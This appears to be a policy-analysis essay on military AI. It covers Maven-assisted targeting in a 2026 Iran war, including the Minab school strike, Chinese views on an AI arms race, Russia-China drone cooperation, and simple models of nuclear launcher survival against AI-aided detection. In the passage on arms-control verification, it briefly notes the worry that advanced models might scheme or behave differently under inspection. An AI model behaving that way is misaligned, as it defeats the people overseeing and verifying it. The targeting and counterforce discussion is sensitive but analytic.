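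American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By September more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

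The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Outsiders therefore do not know how often its suggestions were wrong, how often officers rejected them or how long officers spent on each one. American officials have said more about how the software finds targets than about how it assesses the damage afterwards.

The worst known mistake came on the first day of the war, when American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, in a building that had once belonged to a military complex. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while other reports put the number above 170. Most of the victims were pupils. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the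 role of AI remains unresolved.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, lists outdated satellite images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI among the causes of the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, because an officer looking at the same outdated images as the software would probably approve the same mistake.

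### What a war can prove about AI

The American campaign shows that a large force can use AI for targeting every day in a war, which nobody could have learned from procurement records. How much the software contributed is unclear, because the United States also had years of intelligence on Iran, more than 50,000 service members in the region and a very large supply of weapons. By 29 June it had used munitions worth $22.3 billion, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). An army without those munitions could not have hit 13,000 targets, however quickly its software found them.

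Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing two similar campaigns, one fought with the software and one without it, but no such pair exists. The tenfold increase is instead based on an estimate of what American staffs could have managed before Maven.

The number of targets is also a poor measure of success. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers could use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials said that Maven had largely done what its programmers intended, which was to produce targets. It did not address the political question of whether destroying those targets would make Iran give in.

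In Ukraine, armies and arms makers tend to publish videos of hits, while the drones that specialists take apart are often ones that crashed or that defenders brought down. The videos therefore exaggerate a drone's reliability, and the wrecks may understate it. Captured hardware is still the best evidence of what a drone could do, but it seldom shows what the software was doing in the last minute of a flight.

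### What Chinese officers conclude

PLA Daily drew a more confident conclusion in a commentary published on 23 April 2026, less than two months into the Iran war. It called the conflict a "turning point" for AI in warfare and said that armed forces had for the first time used AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessment. This had "validated" the technology's military value, the commentary said. According to Liu, the rapid conversion of AI into combat power was therefore "inevitable", and the PLA needed it to gain the advantage in future wars. The newspaper called for the PLA to concentrate on battlefield awareness, including software that tracks targets, gives early warning and predicts an enemy's intentions.

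The United States had used AI on a new scale, as the commentary said. But the commentary's view that this proved AI's strategic value had much less support, because the war's outcome was still undecided and the Pentagon had published almost nothing about Maven's errors.

Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences paid more attention to the preparation that the software depended on. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes the argument of one, Kuang Lasheng, that American AI worked quickly because spies, sensors and analysts had recorded the daily movements of Iranian targets for years, and American forces had rehearsed the attack. Kuang cautioned that even a powerful algorithm produces little of value from outdated information. If Kuang is right, the PLA could build its own version of Maven and still be slow against an enemy it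 had not studied as thoroughly.

Two of Kuang's colleagues, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, were as interested in Iran's methods as in America's. They noted that cheap drones had used up far more expensive interceptors, and they recommended spreading command across several headquarters, with backups ready to take over. In May a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security argued that as armies rely more on AI to find targets, the commercial data centres that run it become targets themselves.

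Another academy researcher, Xu Fangming, wrote in PLA Daily that war was moving away from "human-led linear killing" toward AI-enabled "kill webs". In a kill web, many sensors and weapons can replace one another, so the loss of one does not stop an attack. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven and extended the idea to route planning and autonomous attacks. These proposals go further than what American officials say they did in Iran.

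Breaking Defense notes that much of this thinking predates the war and that the articles do not prove any change in Chinese doctrine or purchasing. The researchers mostly saw the war as confirming what they already believed, so the articles are weak evidence that China learned something new from it, but good evidence that it strengthened the case of those who wanted faster adoption.

Zhu Zhaoyi, who directs an institute of Middle East studies at Peking University HSBC Business School, also urged China to learn from the war, Fan reported in the South China Morning Post. Zhu's reason was that China had many new weapons but had had no chance to learn from "actual combat". Zhu added that the gap between American and Chinese equipment narrows the more the US military fights.

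### Training with Russia

The PLA can get closer to combat by training with people who have fought. The Economist reported on 23 July 2026 that Chinese troops had trained at a Russian military complex near Volgograd. They had practised drone operations and urban combat there since 2024, according to NV's *Chinese–Russian military cooperation expands*, which summarizes the article. The complex serves Russia's 8th Guards Combined Arms Army, which has fought extensively in Ukraine. The Economist relied on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence, so outsiders cannot check its report.

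The evidence that China trained Russians is stronger. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2026) found that China secretly trained about 200 Russian military personnel in late 2025, mostly in the use of drones, and that some later returned to the war in Ukraine. Reuters cited three European intelligence agencies and reviewed an agreement that Chinese and Russian officers signed in Beijing on 2 July 2025. Arab News' *China training Russian troops for Ukraine combat* (2026) describes a similar report in the German newspaper Die Welt, which cited secret documents and said the training also covered electronic countermeasures. China says it is neutral in the war.

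Neither programme necessarily involves cooperation on AI, because most drone pilots still steer by hand. But Chinese soldiers who train with Russian veterans would learn how jamming disrupts drones and which kinds of autonomy help.

ISW believes the PLA is particularly interested in Rubicon but will copy Russia only selectively. The Russian army has adapted to a war of fixed positions, and the Russian navy has failed to control the Black Sea against Ukrainian drones. An invasion of Taiwan would require China to control the sea and move quickly after landing. The V2U, with its usual range of 40 to 60 kilometres, could not cross the Taiwan Strait. The PLA may therefore learn more from Russia's naval failures than from its successes on land.

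Direct cooperation on military AI is harder to document. In February 2024 Russian and Chinese officials said they had discussed doctrine and initiatives for the military use of AI. In January 2025 Putin told Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, to cooperate more with Chinese partners. Huawei works with Russian universities and companies, and the Russian arms group Rostec has sent students to China to learn about AI for aircraft engines and robotics. Bondar considers China Russia's most important foreign partner in AI but finds the military consequences of these projects mostly unclear. None is known to have produced a joint weapon or a shared targeting system.

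China has also repeatedly called for international restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, while officials in Russia, its partner, want as few restrictions as possible. Russia has voted accordingly at the UN.

### Combat experience and industrial scale

Russia and China have nearly opposite advantages. Russia can test software at the front, learn within days whether jamming defeats it, and put the successful version into thousands of cheap drones, as it did with the Molniya. But it depends on foreign chips, uses large models developed elsewhere, and has lost many of the people who might have built better ones. The war also pushes Russia to use whatever helps immediately, even if the software might attack a market by mistake.

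China has the world's largest drone industry, strong AI companies and time to test. It can run many small experiments, as the procurement records show, and write common standards before it fields a system in large numbers. But no enemy is trying to defeat its software, so a drone swarm that performs well on state television might fail as soon as it faced jamming like Ukraine's.

The two countries could help each other a great deal, since China lacks combat data and Russia lacks computing power and electronics. Russia's database of drone missions may be the most valuable thing it could offer. If the database works as the ministry claims, it links what each pilot saw under real jamming to what each strike achieved. If Russian engineers also have good records of when the software was steering, they could compare attacks with and without machine vision to measure what it adds. It is not publicly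 known whether Moscow has shared any of this data with Beijing.

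## The Chinese argument that military AI is causing an arms race

PLA writers treated the war with Iran as a reason to adopt AI faster. Civilian scholars in China worry about American officers reasoning the same way, and many expect an arms race. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) contains one of the fullest versions of this argument. Ding Yi works at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao works at Fudan University.

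Ding and Jiang are concerned with "arms race stability", which is low when a build-up by one side readily provokes the other to build up as well. They argue that governments arm according to how threatened they feel, and may overestimate the threat. A government can reassure a rival by showing that its intentions are defensive or by letting the rival inspect its forces. Ding and Jiang think AI makes both much harder.

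### Why restraint is hard to see

Inspectors verify nuclear agreements by examining material, buildings, test sites and missile launchers. Military AI consists largely of software, and Ding and Jiang point out that software can sit unnoticed in an ordinary computing centre. Commercial developers also update it so often that an inspection would soon be out of date. Even an inspector with full access might be unable to tell from the training data and the model's parameters what the system would do in a war.

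Ding and Jiang add that AI systems may deceive inspectors because engineers design them to be "robust". This part of their argument is weak, because robustness means that a system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, not that it hides what it can do. A better reason for the worry is that a model might behave differently under inspection, and Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists "scheming" by the most advanced models among the dangers.

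Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she takes a similar point about inspection from a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. The argument is that physical weapons leave traces of their manufacture, but people can develop and run an AI program wherever there is a networked computer. This overstates how easily large systems can be hidden, since the National University of Defense Technology's cluster of 474 machines left a public contract behind. But counting machines shows how much computing power an army has and very little about how it uses that power.

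Intentions are no easier to judge. A drone can scout for a defending army or attack the other side's bases, and a missile defence system may also be able to attack. Ding and Jiang cite Jervis's 1978 article on this confusion between attack and defence.

Civilian progress in AI adds to the confusion. Governments controlled nuclear weapons and many other military inventions at first, but companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI lead in AI. According to Ding and Jiang, agreements become harder to reach and enforce as more parties get involved, and companies spread the technology by cutting its price. Ding and Jiang point to the US military's close work with technology firms. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives Washington the same reason to be suspicious of Chinese technology firms.

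Civilian and military AI will become harder to separate if China spreads AI through its whole economy. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' Tsinghua collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University contrasts an American path, which relies on a few companies' most powerful models, with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path" of computing networks, shared data and applications in many industries. Lu is writing about economic development, not weapons, but an American analyst would struggle to tell whether a new Chinese computing centre would serve car factories or target recognition.

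How much all this matters depends largely on how much a lead in military AI is worth. Major General Hu Xiaofeng feared that a country left behind might never catch up, and also wrote, "We can't be eager for quick success, but we can't sit still". Ding and Jiang suggest that control through machine intelligence may come to decide wars as land power and sea power once did. Jiang reports that some experts believe AI favours the attacker so strongly that whoever strikes first will win. Jiang doubts that both countries could live with such a belief, and warns that overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI is dangerous in itself. The war with Iran gives little support to the idea that a lead is decisive, since Iran did not give in despite facing far better targeting software.

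### Who is to blame

Ding and Jiang blame the United States. They say Washington pursues military AI to preserve its supremacy, and China is "forced" to make up for its own weaknesses. Their article came out of a Shanghai research project on AI in US nuclear forces, which helps explain its focus on American programmes. Jiang says Beijing similarly believes that the unilateralism of particular countries, more than the technology, is making the world less safe. Fu complains that Washington restricts China's technology and has shown little interest in discussing AI governance with Beijing, though the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue.

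Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre, reaches a similar view in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) by applying the security dilemma as the political scientist John Herz described it in 1950. Herz said it arises because no authority can protect states from one another and because they are unsure of each other's intentions. Xiao finds both conditions in AI. No binding treaty governs the technology. Made in China 2025 and the Belt and Road Initiative made American officials wary, and the export controls that followed looked to China like an attempt to hold back its development.

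Herz's theory makes it harder to blame one country. If nobody can tell what software is for, two governments with purely defensive aims could still race. Blaming Washington requires a further argument, perhaps that the country in the lead can more safely slow down first. Americans could answer that they would then soon lose the lead.

Qi Haotian of Peking University assigns China a share of the responsibility in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, an essay published on the website China-US Focus (Qi, 2026). According to Qi, each country tends to answer the other's new deployments with equal or greater effort, so both could "win the race but lose security". China has repeatedly denied wanting an AI arms race, but Qi thinks neither country is willing to look weak. Qi considers the situation worse than a security dilemma because both governments also want to use AI to shift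 the balance in their favour.

*Escaping the Trap* (2024), by Cai Cuihong of Fudan and Zhang Luyao, also describes a competition that has led both countries to speed up their work on intelligent weapons. Cai and Zhang warn of five traps that reinforce one another and could catch both sides.

Xiao and Qi's accounts imply different remedies. If fear drives the race, the two governments can slow it by reassuring each other. But if each wants an advantage, a government that is reassured and stops arming gives its rival a chance to get ahead.

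### A game for two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain their military AI or race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the state that receives it.

| A state's own choice | Payoff if the other restrains itself | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A state gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint if its rival shows restraint, and 2 from racing and 1 from restraint if its rival races. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so both states race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing.

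Now suppose that a lone lead is worth only 2.5, perhaps because hurried software often fails. Restraint becomes the better answer to restraint, since 3 is more than 2.5. Racing is still the better answer to racing. What a state should do now depends on *p*, the probability that the other will restrain itself:

Restraint pays 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Racing pays 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

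Racing and restraint have the same expected payoff when *p*, the chance that the rival restrains itself, is two thirds. Above that, restraint has the higher payoff. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. Each state would be happy to restrain itself if the other did too, but a state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 percent will race.

The necessary probability also falls, from two thirds to one half, if the payoff for being the only one to hold back rises from 1 to 1.5.

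States face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint possible even in the first game. Suppose each state restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and then races permanently. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. Restraint is worthwhile if a state values each round at least half as much as the one before it. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, that threshold rises from 50 to about 71 percent. Hidden software therefore makes restraint harder even between states that expect to deal with each other for decades.

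It is not obvious which game the United States and China are in. Kania (Brookings, 2020) judged that major militaries would not accept serious limits on developing autonomous weapons because of the advantage they might gain later, which fits the first game. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the Lancaster study of 140 articles, found that Chinese authors up to 2022 wrote more about catching up with the United States than about overtaking it. This fits the second game a little better, though a country that is behind would probably write about catching up in either game.

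### Changing the payoffs or the beliefs

Some Chinese proposals would make racing less rewarding. Jiang wants to ban uncrewed craft from carrying nuclear weapons, starting with a promise by both countries not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. They would also promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems. Both measures are meant to reduce the advantage of being the only one ahead. Jiang also argues that nuclear deterrence will keep working as long as each side can reliably retaliate. In the game, that assurance raises the payoff for a state that holds back alone, because falling behind in AI would no longer leave it defenceless.

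A ban changes states' incentives only if those that break it are likely to be penalized. Inspectors could look at aircraft, although Ding and Jiang expect the American B-21 bomber to come in both crewed and uncrewed versions, which would make the two types harder to tell apart. A promise not to tamper with another country's training data would be much harder to check.

Most of the other proposals are meant to change beliefs. Ding and Jiang recommend hotlines, advance notice of sensitive military activities, regular meetings of senior officials, and research into how AI models reach their decisions. Xiao proposes that each country define the areas where it will not cooperate, stop expanding them, and share safety practices in less sensitive areas.

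Qi proposes a channel only for checking whether a dangerous AI-related fault is real and whether it is spreading. Messages would include the time of the incident, the affected sector, any signs of faked data, the containment steps taken, and how sure the sender was about who had caused it. This would help officials tell an accident from an attack. They would not learn what the other country was building, so the channel could help prevent a war without doing much to slow the arms race. Qi's suggestion that the two sides share some of their testing methods would do more to slow it, because a country that knows its rival tests carefully has less reason to cut its own tests short.

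Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, doubts that progress will be quick. Sun thinks the two countries cannot be open in the near term about their most important weapons, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, partly because the technology may have benefits there. Sun would rather persuade other nuclear powers to accept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons than rush the two militaries into detailed talks. Jiang also admits that Jiang's own proposals all fall far short of credible assurances that each side could verify.

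*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three meetings of an unofficial dialogue between Tsinghua, Brookings and other institutions, which began in Beijing in October 2019. By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds. The participants have worked on shared norms, such as applying the laws of war to AI weapons and keeping those weapons away from nuclear power plants and large dams. These norms would protect civilians by restricting how armies use weapons, but they would not limit how many weapons armies build. Focusing on how weapons are used makes sense if arming cannot be stopped. In 2020 Fu told a forum that experts considered the weaponization of AI "inevitable" and that the world therefore needed a way to govern it, according to Zheng in the South China Morning Post.

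Ding and Jiang also urge China to build up its own AI forces, with better chips, algorithms, early-warning systems and uncrewed weapons, so that it can "overtake on the bend". Building up is the right response in either game if the rival will probably race. But an American official who reads this advice will think Chinese restraint less likely, and will have more reason to race too.

Vague promises have a similar effect. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of official, military and academic sources, finds that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. The ambiguity leaves the PLA free to develop what it wants, but American officials cannot rely much on a promise whose limits they do not know.

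### Do the two countries respond to each other?

Chinese and American plans and writings provide fairly good evidence that the two countries are responding to each other. According to the Lancaster study, Chinese defence writers showed little interest in military AI before 2015. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington was making the technology a national priority. Foreign analysts later noticed considerable similarities between those reports and China's own plan of July 2017.

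In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania wrote that worries about China's progress had also encouraged calls for an American strategy, and that the American AI Initiative of February 2019 was an important step toward one. Kania found that concern about American work was one reason for the PLA's interest in "cognitive electronic warfare", which uses machine learning to adapt to an enemy's signals. This example is more useful than the national plans because it involves the same military technology on both sides.

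Ding and Jiang's examples of a Chinese response, which include the DF-41 and DF-17 missiles, are less convincing. Chinese state television was already praising the DF-41's test record in November 2017, seven months after Project Maven began, and long-range missiles take many years to develop. China may have designed these missiles with American sensors and missile defences in mind, but they cannot have been a response to the recent wave of American military AI.

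Many Chinese purchases are equally hard to interpret. When a PLA office asks for software that recognizes submarines by their sound, it is responding to American submarines, which would be a threat even if the US Navy used no AI. The PLA would want software to manage its warehouses whatever the Americans did.

The amounts spent are also evidence against an arms race. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) called concerns about an AI arms race "overblown" because military spending on AI was modest and looked like routine adoption of a new technology. By the Pentagon's count, its unclassified AI budget rose from $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021, which was still well under 1 percent of US defence spending. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre has put the share at roughly 1 percent, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez.

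Budgets are a poor measure of this kind of competition, though. Software is cheap compared with ships, much of the spending is secret, and an army can adapt a free commercial model for almost nothing. Armies might also race by shortening testing or loosening the rules on when a weapon may fire, neither of which would cost money. The CNAS assessment also came five years before American forces used Maven to help choose thousands of targets in Iran.

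### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Scharre prefers to call it an "adoption competition", decided by whose military culture can put the technology to use. This fits Chinese specialists' accounts of paper records and units that do not share data, problems a better algorithm would not solve. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) had already rejected the "arms race" label and argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. Fu relays the view of Kissinger and his two co-authors, whose book came out in 2021, that there was no clear evidence of an active race in AI weapons.

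Kania also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology. Software that reads X-rays for a hospital is not a weapon, even if engineers can later adapt the same methods to find missile launchers. Describing all AI progress as part of an arms race would therefore exaggerate the military danger and could make ordinary commerce look hostile.

Those who call it an arms race can reply that two sides can race even if they aren't competing over one type of weapon that outsiders can count. Cai and Zhang accept that AI does not fit the traditional model of an arms race, partly because information travels faster and states have to reassess the benefits and drawbacks, but they treat it as a new kind of arms competition.

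The term "arms race" suits some narrow contests well. In Ukraine, jamming led engineers to build drones that steer themselves during the final approach, and each improvement gives the other side something new to defeat. The term is much less accurate for AI as a whole, or for software for managing supplies that an army would have bought anyway. An "adoption competition" can also be dangerous if it leads armies to cut testing short.

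### Whether talk of a race makes one more likely

The Lancaster study warns that talk of an AI race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Claims that China was winning helped motivate the Biden administration to restrict sales of advanced chips, which Chinese observers then took as proof that Washington wanted to hold their country back. CSET found that Chinese experts cite the American lead when asking for more investment. Americans worry about losing the race, while Chinese authors worry mostly about closing the gap, but both fears lead to more spending.

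Many writers also compare the rivalry to the Cold War. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how these writers justify the comparison and finds numerous ways to challenge it. Xiao Qian argues in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that if governments treat every advance in AI as a gain for one side and a loss for the other, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult when they need it most.

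Talk of an AI race is probably not the main cause of the rivalry between China and the United States. Without it, both countries would still plan for a possible war over Taiwan, and the US Third Offset Strategy dates from 2014, before the phrase became popular. Such talk probably does more to help officers and companies in both countries who are seeking funding. Chinese scholars who warn of an arms race may also help these groups, especially when, like Ding and Jiang, they recommend a Chinese build-up.

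These warnings also do not show what most Chinese experts think. Several of the scholars who give them take part in dialogues with Americans and publish in English, so they may be unusually interested in cooperation. Most writers sampled in the Lancaster study wanted faster adoption, but that sample is also biased, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it.

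## Chinese fears for the survival and control of nuclear forces

Ding and Jiang object to American military AI because of its effects on crises as well as arms races. They call a crisis unstable if one side would gain a clear advantage by striking first, and they think AI could give the United States that advantage over China. Chinese writers fear that software will help American forces find China's missiles before China can fire them. They also fear that software inside nuclear command and control, the system through which a country orders or withholds the use of its nuclear weapons, could mislead the leaders who rely on it.

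### A small force meant to retaliate

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It can therefore deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its missiles would survive the attack for it to retaliate.

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. China probably stores nearly all of them separately from their missiles, which it calls a "moderate" level of alert. The accompanying table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026. If a threat appeared, the Central Military Commission would raise the alert in stages. Units would fit warheads to missiles and disperse their launchers, some into tunnels spread across large mountain areas.

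China's nuclear force is growing quickly. China has been building about 350 new missile silos, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon once projected 1,500 warheads for 2035, which would still be less than half the present American stockpile.

The same improvement in an enemy's detection hurts a small force more than a large one. If an attacker destroys 81 percent of a thousand missiles, 190 remain, but if it destroys 81 percent of a hundred, only 19 do. A defence with a few dozen interceptors would barely weaken retaliation by 190 missiles but might stop all 19. China's submarines face a similar problem. China has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles, with 12 missiles each, while the United States has 14 such submarines. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a Beijing scholar who says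 that China's submarines are fewer and perform worse than those of other nuclear powers.

American policy adds to the fear. Under mutually assured destruction, neither side can escape unacceptable damage, no matter who strikes first. Even Barack Obama's administration avoided describing relations with China that way, according to Brookings (2019). The United States instead sought weapons that could limit the damage it would suffer.

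Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued in 2018 that AI can be dangerous if it weakens the credibility of nuclear retaliation, even without making retaliation impossible, according to Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. A government might then fire early or build more weapons, even if it has overestimated the other side's software.

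### From sensor to interceptor

An attack on a hidden missile force would follow the same kill chain as other strikes, and AI could help at each step. Software would search data from satellites, radars, drones and undersea sensors for launchers or submarines, and predict where a moving launcher would go next. Precision weapons would then have to reach the launcher before it moved. Missile defences would try to shoot down any missiles China still fired.

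Ding and Jiang cite American projects to support this account. They describe stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and software that turns the sensors' data into constantly updated pictures of missile positions and patrols. They also cite a University of Missouri team that trained a program to find suspected Chinese air-defence missile sites in satellite images. That program is a poor guide to hunting nuclear launchers, because an air-defence site usually stays in place long enough for a satellite to pass over it again.

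Their evidence on missile defence is also mixed. The US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to tracking missiles and telling targets apart, which would help against decoys. But Pathfinder, a system that analyses North American radar data, had so far been shown to detect small drones, which is very different from identifying a warhead in space. Chinese planners also have to consider what the United States may build later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that in January 2025 President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of air and missile defences.

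Many Chinese experts worry most about conventional weapons, because an American president might be more willing to use them than nuclear ones against China's nuclear forces. PLA Daily warned in 2021 that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy missiles, headquarters and warning radars. It called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", meaning that only one side could still destroy the other.

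A cyberattack could have the same effect as destroying missiles by preventing launch orders from reaching them. According to the Jamestown Foundation, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology fear that AI could "paralyze" nuclear systems so quickly that a government would feel pressure to use its weapons before losing the ability to do so. The government might also not know who was responsible. In September 2026, experts in a US-China dialogue warned that AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

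Some Chinese analysts see the same technology as an opportunity. They have proposed cheap underwater drones that would monitor the narrow passages American missile submarines have to use, then follow the submarines out to sea. American officers could view these proposals much as Chinese officers view the Missouri program.

### A calculation with 100 launchers

Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one missile. The real force is about this size. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* lists 104 launchers for the single-warhead DF-31A and DF-31AG, plus 28 for the mobile DF-41, which can carry up to three warheads. The percentages below are invented.

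Call the number of launchers *N*, the chance that an attacker finds any one of them *f*, and the chance that it destroys a launcher it has found *k*. The expected number of survivors is:

Survivors = *N* × (1 − *f* × *k*)

If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers and a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it finds, 55 launchers survive on average. If better software raises the chance of finding each launcher to 90 percent, the attacker destroys 81 on average and 19 survive.

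| Case | Launchers | Chance of finding each | Chance of destroying one once found | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 90% | 55 |
| Better detection | 100 | 90% | 90% | 19 |
| Better detection, more launchers | 290 | 90% | 90% | 55 |
| Better detection, more movement | 100 | 90% | 50% | 55 |

If China could respond only by building more launchers, it would have to nearly triple its force, to about 290 (55 ÷ 0.19), to have 55 survivors again. American planners would see 190 new launchers and might suspect a more ambitious aim. They could respond by planning to fire two weapons at every launcher they found. If each weapon had a separate 90 percent chance of success, about 32 of the 290 launchers would survive, though the attack would take more than 500 weapons.

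Missile defence increases the effect of better detection. Better detection alone cuts the number of surviving missiles by about two-thirds, from 55 to 19. Against a defence that reliably stops 15 missiles, it cuts the number that reach their targets by nine-tenths, from 40 to four.

The formula assumes that every launcher is equally easy to find and that the attacker has a weapon for each one it finds. It also assumes that any launcher the attacker misses can still fire, and that China launches nothing until the attack is over. A force of 290 might be easier to find if the new launchers shared the same garages, or harder if they overloaded the attacker's sensors.

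An average of 19 launchers would survive whether or not the attacker's chances of finding each one are independent, but the range of likely outcomes would differ. If the chances are independent, usually between about 11 and 27 launchers will survive. Real launchers share roads, radios and headquarters, so an attacker might find most of them together or hardly any. Suppose that nine times out of ten the attacker has broken into their communications and finds all 100, and otherwise it finds none. The average is still 19, but either about ten launchers survive or all 100 do. China would have to worry about being left with only ten, but a one-in-ten chance of full nuclear retaliation would give the attacker a strong reason not to strike.

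### Decoys, movement and deception

Moving launchers can achieve as much as new construction. If launchers move often enough to cut the attacker's chance of destroying one it has found from 90 to 50 percent, 55 of the original 100 survive. Movement would work against weapons that take half an hour to arrive, but much less well against a drone already overhead.

Decoys help most when the attacker is short of weapons. Suppose China has 100 real launchers and adds 100 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from them. The attacker finds 90 percent of everything, or 180 apparent targets, but has only 90 weapons. It aims about half of them at decoys, and about 60 real launchers survive. If the attacker had 180 weapons, or software that recognized the decoys, the number would drop back to 19. The value of decoys therefore depends partly on whether their designers can keep ahead of the people who train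 the software.

Chen and Zhu listed similar remedies: attacking the enemy's sensors, generating misleading inputs for its software and practising strategic deception. They also accepted that these steps could deepen the security dilemma and cause misjudgements. An army that hides its missiles better gives the other side less information about its preparations.

Mobile forces are also harder to control. A launcher in a forest with its warhead fitted is safer from attack than one in a garage, but Beijing has to trust its crew. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi's purges, which have reached the leaders of the Rocket Force, make him unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal circumstances. Beijing's limited trust in its officers may therefore leave its missiles more exposed to attack at the start of a crisis.

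### What the hunt for Iran's launchers shows

For decades, the standard evidence that mobile missiles survive attack was the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's Scud launchers. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that recent attacks on strategic forces will challenge confidence in the survival of such missiles. It describes China's force, which still relies on mobile launchers, as "significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect".

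Newer evidence from the war with Iran is conflicting. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) described crews who had minutes to hide their launchers before a missile arrived. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported that Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers. It also quoted the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, who thinks Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first to succeed against mobile launchers on a large scale.

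In mid-March 2026 Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers, but this figure had barely changed after a week of intensive strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). In a confidential assessment, however, the CIA believed Iran had kept roughly 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers, according to a Washington Post report cited by secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. Iran may have repaired or dug out some launchers between the two estimates, or Israel and the United States may have counted differently.

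Even Israel's figure would be a poor result for a country trying to disarm a nuclear power. Destroying two-thirds of 100 launchers would leave 33, each with a warhead that could destroy much of a city. China would also be harder to search than Iran, because it is far larger and American aircraft could not easily circle over its interior. Iran's crews had to keep coming out to fire, whereas a Chinese crew could wait in a tunnel. An attack in peacetime could hit many Chinese launchers in their garages, but Kristensen and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely, because a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension in which China could disperse its forces. They conclude that no attacker could stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles.

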